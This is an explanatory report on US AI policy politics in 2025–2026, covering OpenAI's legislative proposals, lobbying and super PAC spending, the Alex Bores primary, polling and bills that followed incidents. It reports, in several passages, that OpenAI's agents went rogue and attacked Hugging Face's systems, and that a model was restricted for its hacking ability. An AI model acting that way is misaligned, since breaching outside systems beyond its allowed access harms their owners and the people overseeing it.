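The rules would cover only a few well-funded laboratories and would not restrict open-weight models as such. Lehane also wanted a duty to warn outsiders promptly if a model under development or testing breaches their security and materially accesses or damages their systems or confidential data. This duty would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. He added that shared standards should specify when development must slow or stop.

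OpenAI did not endorse a particular federal bill, saying only that it expected to support legislation that materially raised the safety bar. Its call also did not mention overriding state laws on frontier safety. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company's more detailed plan would have Congress do this in exchange for federal rules. State legislators had objected to much the same trade in June.

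The same post endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 on independent verifiers and AB 1405 on auditors. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement could influence only Newsom, who signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day.

### Lobbying and campaign money

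Companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. For 2024, Meta reported about $24 million, OpenAI about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $0.7 million. These figures cover lobbying on every subject, so they don't show how much Meta spent on AI, and they exclude state lobbying. A large budget did not guarantee success, since the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws failed despite Meta's support.

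Most of the new money has gone into elections. Three super PAC networks focus mainly on AI policy. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts to help or defeat candidates, as long as it doesn't coordinate with them.

| Network | Main backers | Aim | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Lighter rules | Over $100 million raised by June 2026 |
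| Meta's own committees | Meta | State candidates friendly to the AI industry | About $65 million committed by early 2026 |
| Public First | Anthropic and other donors | Stronger rules | At least $20 million from Anthropic |

These amounts are not strictly comparable, because one is money raised, another is a commitment and the third is a single donor's contribution. They measure the resources of groups that care about AI policy, not spending on advertisements made with AI. By June, Leading the Future had entered nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

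### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive test of this money was the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was leaving. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which supported the act, says Bores was the first politician Leading the Future named as a target. Leading the Future seemed to want to make an example of him.

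The advertisements were often about who was paying for them. During one televised debate, three of the five commercials in one break were about Bores, according to Fortune (2026). The three gave voters little information about the RAISE Act. One, from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, said corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. Another, supporting Bores, had a robotic voice that introduced itself as an AI super PAC designed to destroy him.

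Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, on 23 June 2026, with 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39.1%. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* cites federal election data showing that outside groups spent $19.26 million for Bores and $8.15 million against him. It links all the money on his side to Anthropic, which seems too broad because NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts the Public First network's share at roughly $13 million. Other allied groups probably spent the rest.

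Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, so money alone did not decide the race. Lasher also had Nadler's backing. Leading the Future's attacks may have caused Bores's four-point loss, but they also made him famous, and he might have done worse without them. The super PAC did not gain an obvious ally in Lasher, who told both AI companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

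The campaign could still have frightened other legislators, which was arguably its main purpose. There is little sign of that in Illinois, where the House passed SB 315 unanimously about a month before the primary. But two leading developers supported that bill, so voting for it carried little political risk. A vote on a strict bill that every large company opposed would be a better test, but no legislature held one in 2026. Fear of the super PACs may be one reason, but this is hard to confirm because legislators rarely explain why they didn't introduce a bill.

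### What the polls measure

Large majorities of Americans support AI safety rules. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or speed up development even if that meant reducing those rules. About 80% chose the rules. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers even if that slowed development, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

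These polls are more useful because their questions mention a drawback. Kalkar and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by Fathom in which 70% of respondents called independent verification organisations "an important first step". Fathom promotes these organisations, and few respondents could have heard of them beforehand, so the answers probably depended a lot on how the survey described them.

A poll's wording can reverse its result when voters don't know the bill. In August 2024, a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, found 28% of likely voters in favour of the bill, while polls for its supporters found more than 70% in favour.

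Even a real majority may have little influence if few people choose candidates based on the issue. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 86% want AI rules and 14% oppose them. If 2% of each group would switch candidates over the issue, a legislator who supports rules gains 1,720 voters and loses 280. The net gain of 1,440 is 1.4% of the electorate, which matters only in a close race. If opponents care more and 10% of them would switch, the legislator loses 1,400 voters and the net gain falls to 320.

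Very few Americans named AI when Gallup asked them in 2025 for the country's most important problem. Even voters who care only about AI can find it hard to choose between candidates, as in the Manhattan primary, where both leading candidates wanted to regulate it. And a legislator can't tell from the public's general wish for safety rules whether to vote for disclosure, audits or licensing, or whether Congress should override the states.

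Public opinion is a weak explanation for why some bills passed and others failed. Majorities favoured safety rules throughout the period, both when SB 53 became law and when Congress ignored Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill. That support does help explain why opponents usually say they want better rules or federal ones rather than none.

AI had clearly become a more prominent issue by the autumn of 2026. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said it was consistently among the top issues when he talked to voters at home, according to LaCasse. Foster wants a select committee on AI, so he had a reason to stress this, and the voters who talk to him are not a random sample.

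The Democrats won the November midterms, but that doesn't show voters were choosing an AI policy. People had many other reasons to vote against the president's party, and both parties are divided over AI. The election's effect on who controls the agenda is more certain. Before the election, House Democrats were preparing a select committee that could subpoena companies, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it. LaCasse notes that Democrats on committees that already oversee AI might resist giving up some of their role.

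### Incidents and the bills around them

Three events in 2026 drew unusual attention from legislators. In April Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the only accident of the three. In the second week of September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Gold reported.

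| Measure | When it began | Event shortly before its next step | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | September 2025 | Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation | Sponsors demanded a vote but did not get one |
| California SB 813 | March 2025 | Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation | Signed on 9 September in a weaker form |
| Illinois SB 315 | Announced 13 May 2026 | Mythos Preview | Enacted in July |
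| FRONTIER Act | House draft in June 2026 | Hugging Face attack | Stricter revisions in November, no vote |
| Senate talks | Close to a bill by July 2026 | Coxon's resignation | Resumed, then stalled |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced 3 September 2026 | Hugging Face attack | Introduced, no vote |
| Newsom's order on incident reporting | 18 September 2026 | Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation | Recommendations due in November |

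Most of these measures were under way before the event people now connect with them. SB 813 had already passed the legislature when Coxon resigned. Sanders and Casar announced their ban several days before he resigned, so his resignation cannot have prompted it, though the Hugging Face attack may have.

Illinois's SB 315 is the law that an event is most likely to have helped pass. Legislators announced it about a month after Mythos Preview, and news coverage of the bill mentioned the model. But Didech, the House sponsor, had already proposed audits in an earlier bill, and OpenAI's testimony stressed the value of a national standard. Mythos probably made the bill easier to defend without being the reason for it.

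Congress offers a clearer example of an incident reviving an old proposal. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal, who were pressing for a vote on their testing bill, wrote to congressional leaders that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Ted Lieu renewed his campaign for a mandatory shutdown mechanism, and Trahan and Obernolte promoted the FRONTIER Act.

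Solender says Congress does most of its bipartisan work after crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Those crises killed people or directly threatened members of Congress. The Hugging Face attack did neither, and its damage was hard for the public to see. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the election. The next day, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". With both men resisting, no bill reached the floor, even though the incident was widely reported.

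Anthropic and OpenAI acted before Congress did. In September they promised to give independent evaluators access to their models before deployment and privileges similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues attribute the promises to public and political pressure and report that disputes had already begun over what the evaluators may publish. Voluntary promises like these can improve safety quickly, but they can also weaken the case for a law if legislators decide the companies are dealing with the problem.

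The incidents affected what legislators proposed more than what they enacted. Trahan's stricter November revisions and Newsom's order on incident reporting both followed the Hugging Face attack and came within four months of OpenAI's disclosure. The order addressed a gap the attack had exposed. SB 53 took more than eight months from introduction to signature, after a year of work on SB 1047, so new laws prompted by the summer's incidents are unlikely before 2027.
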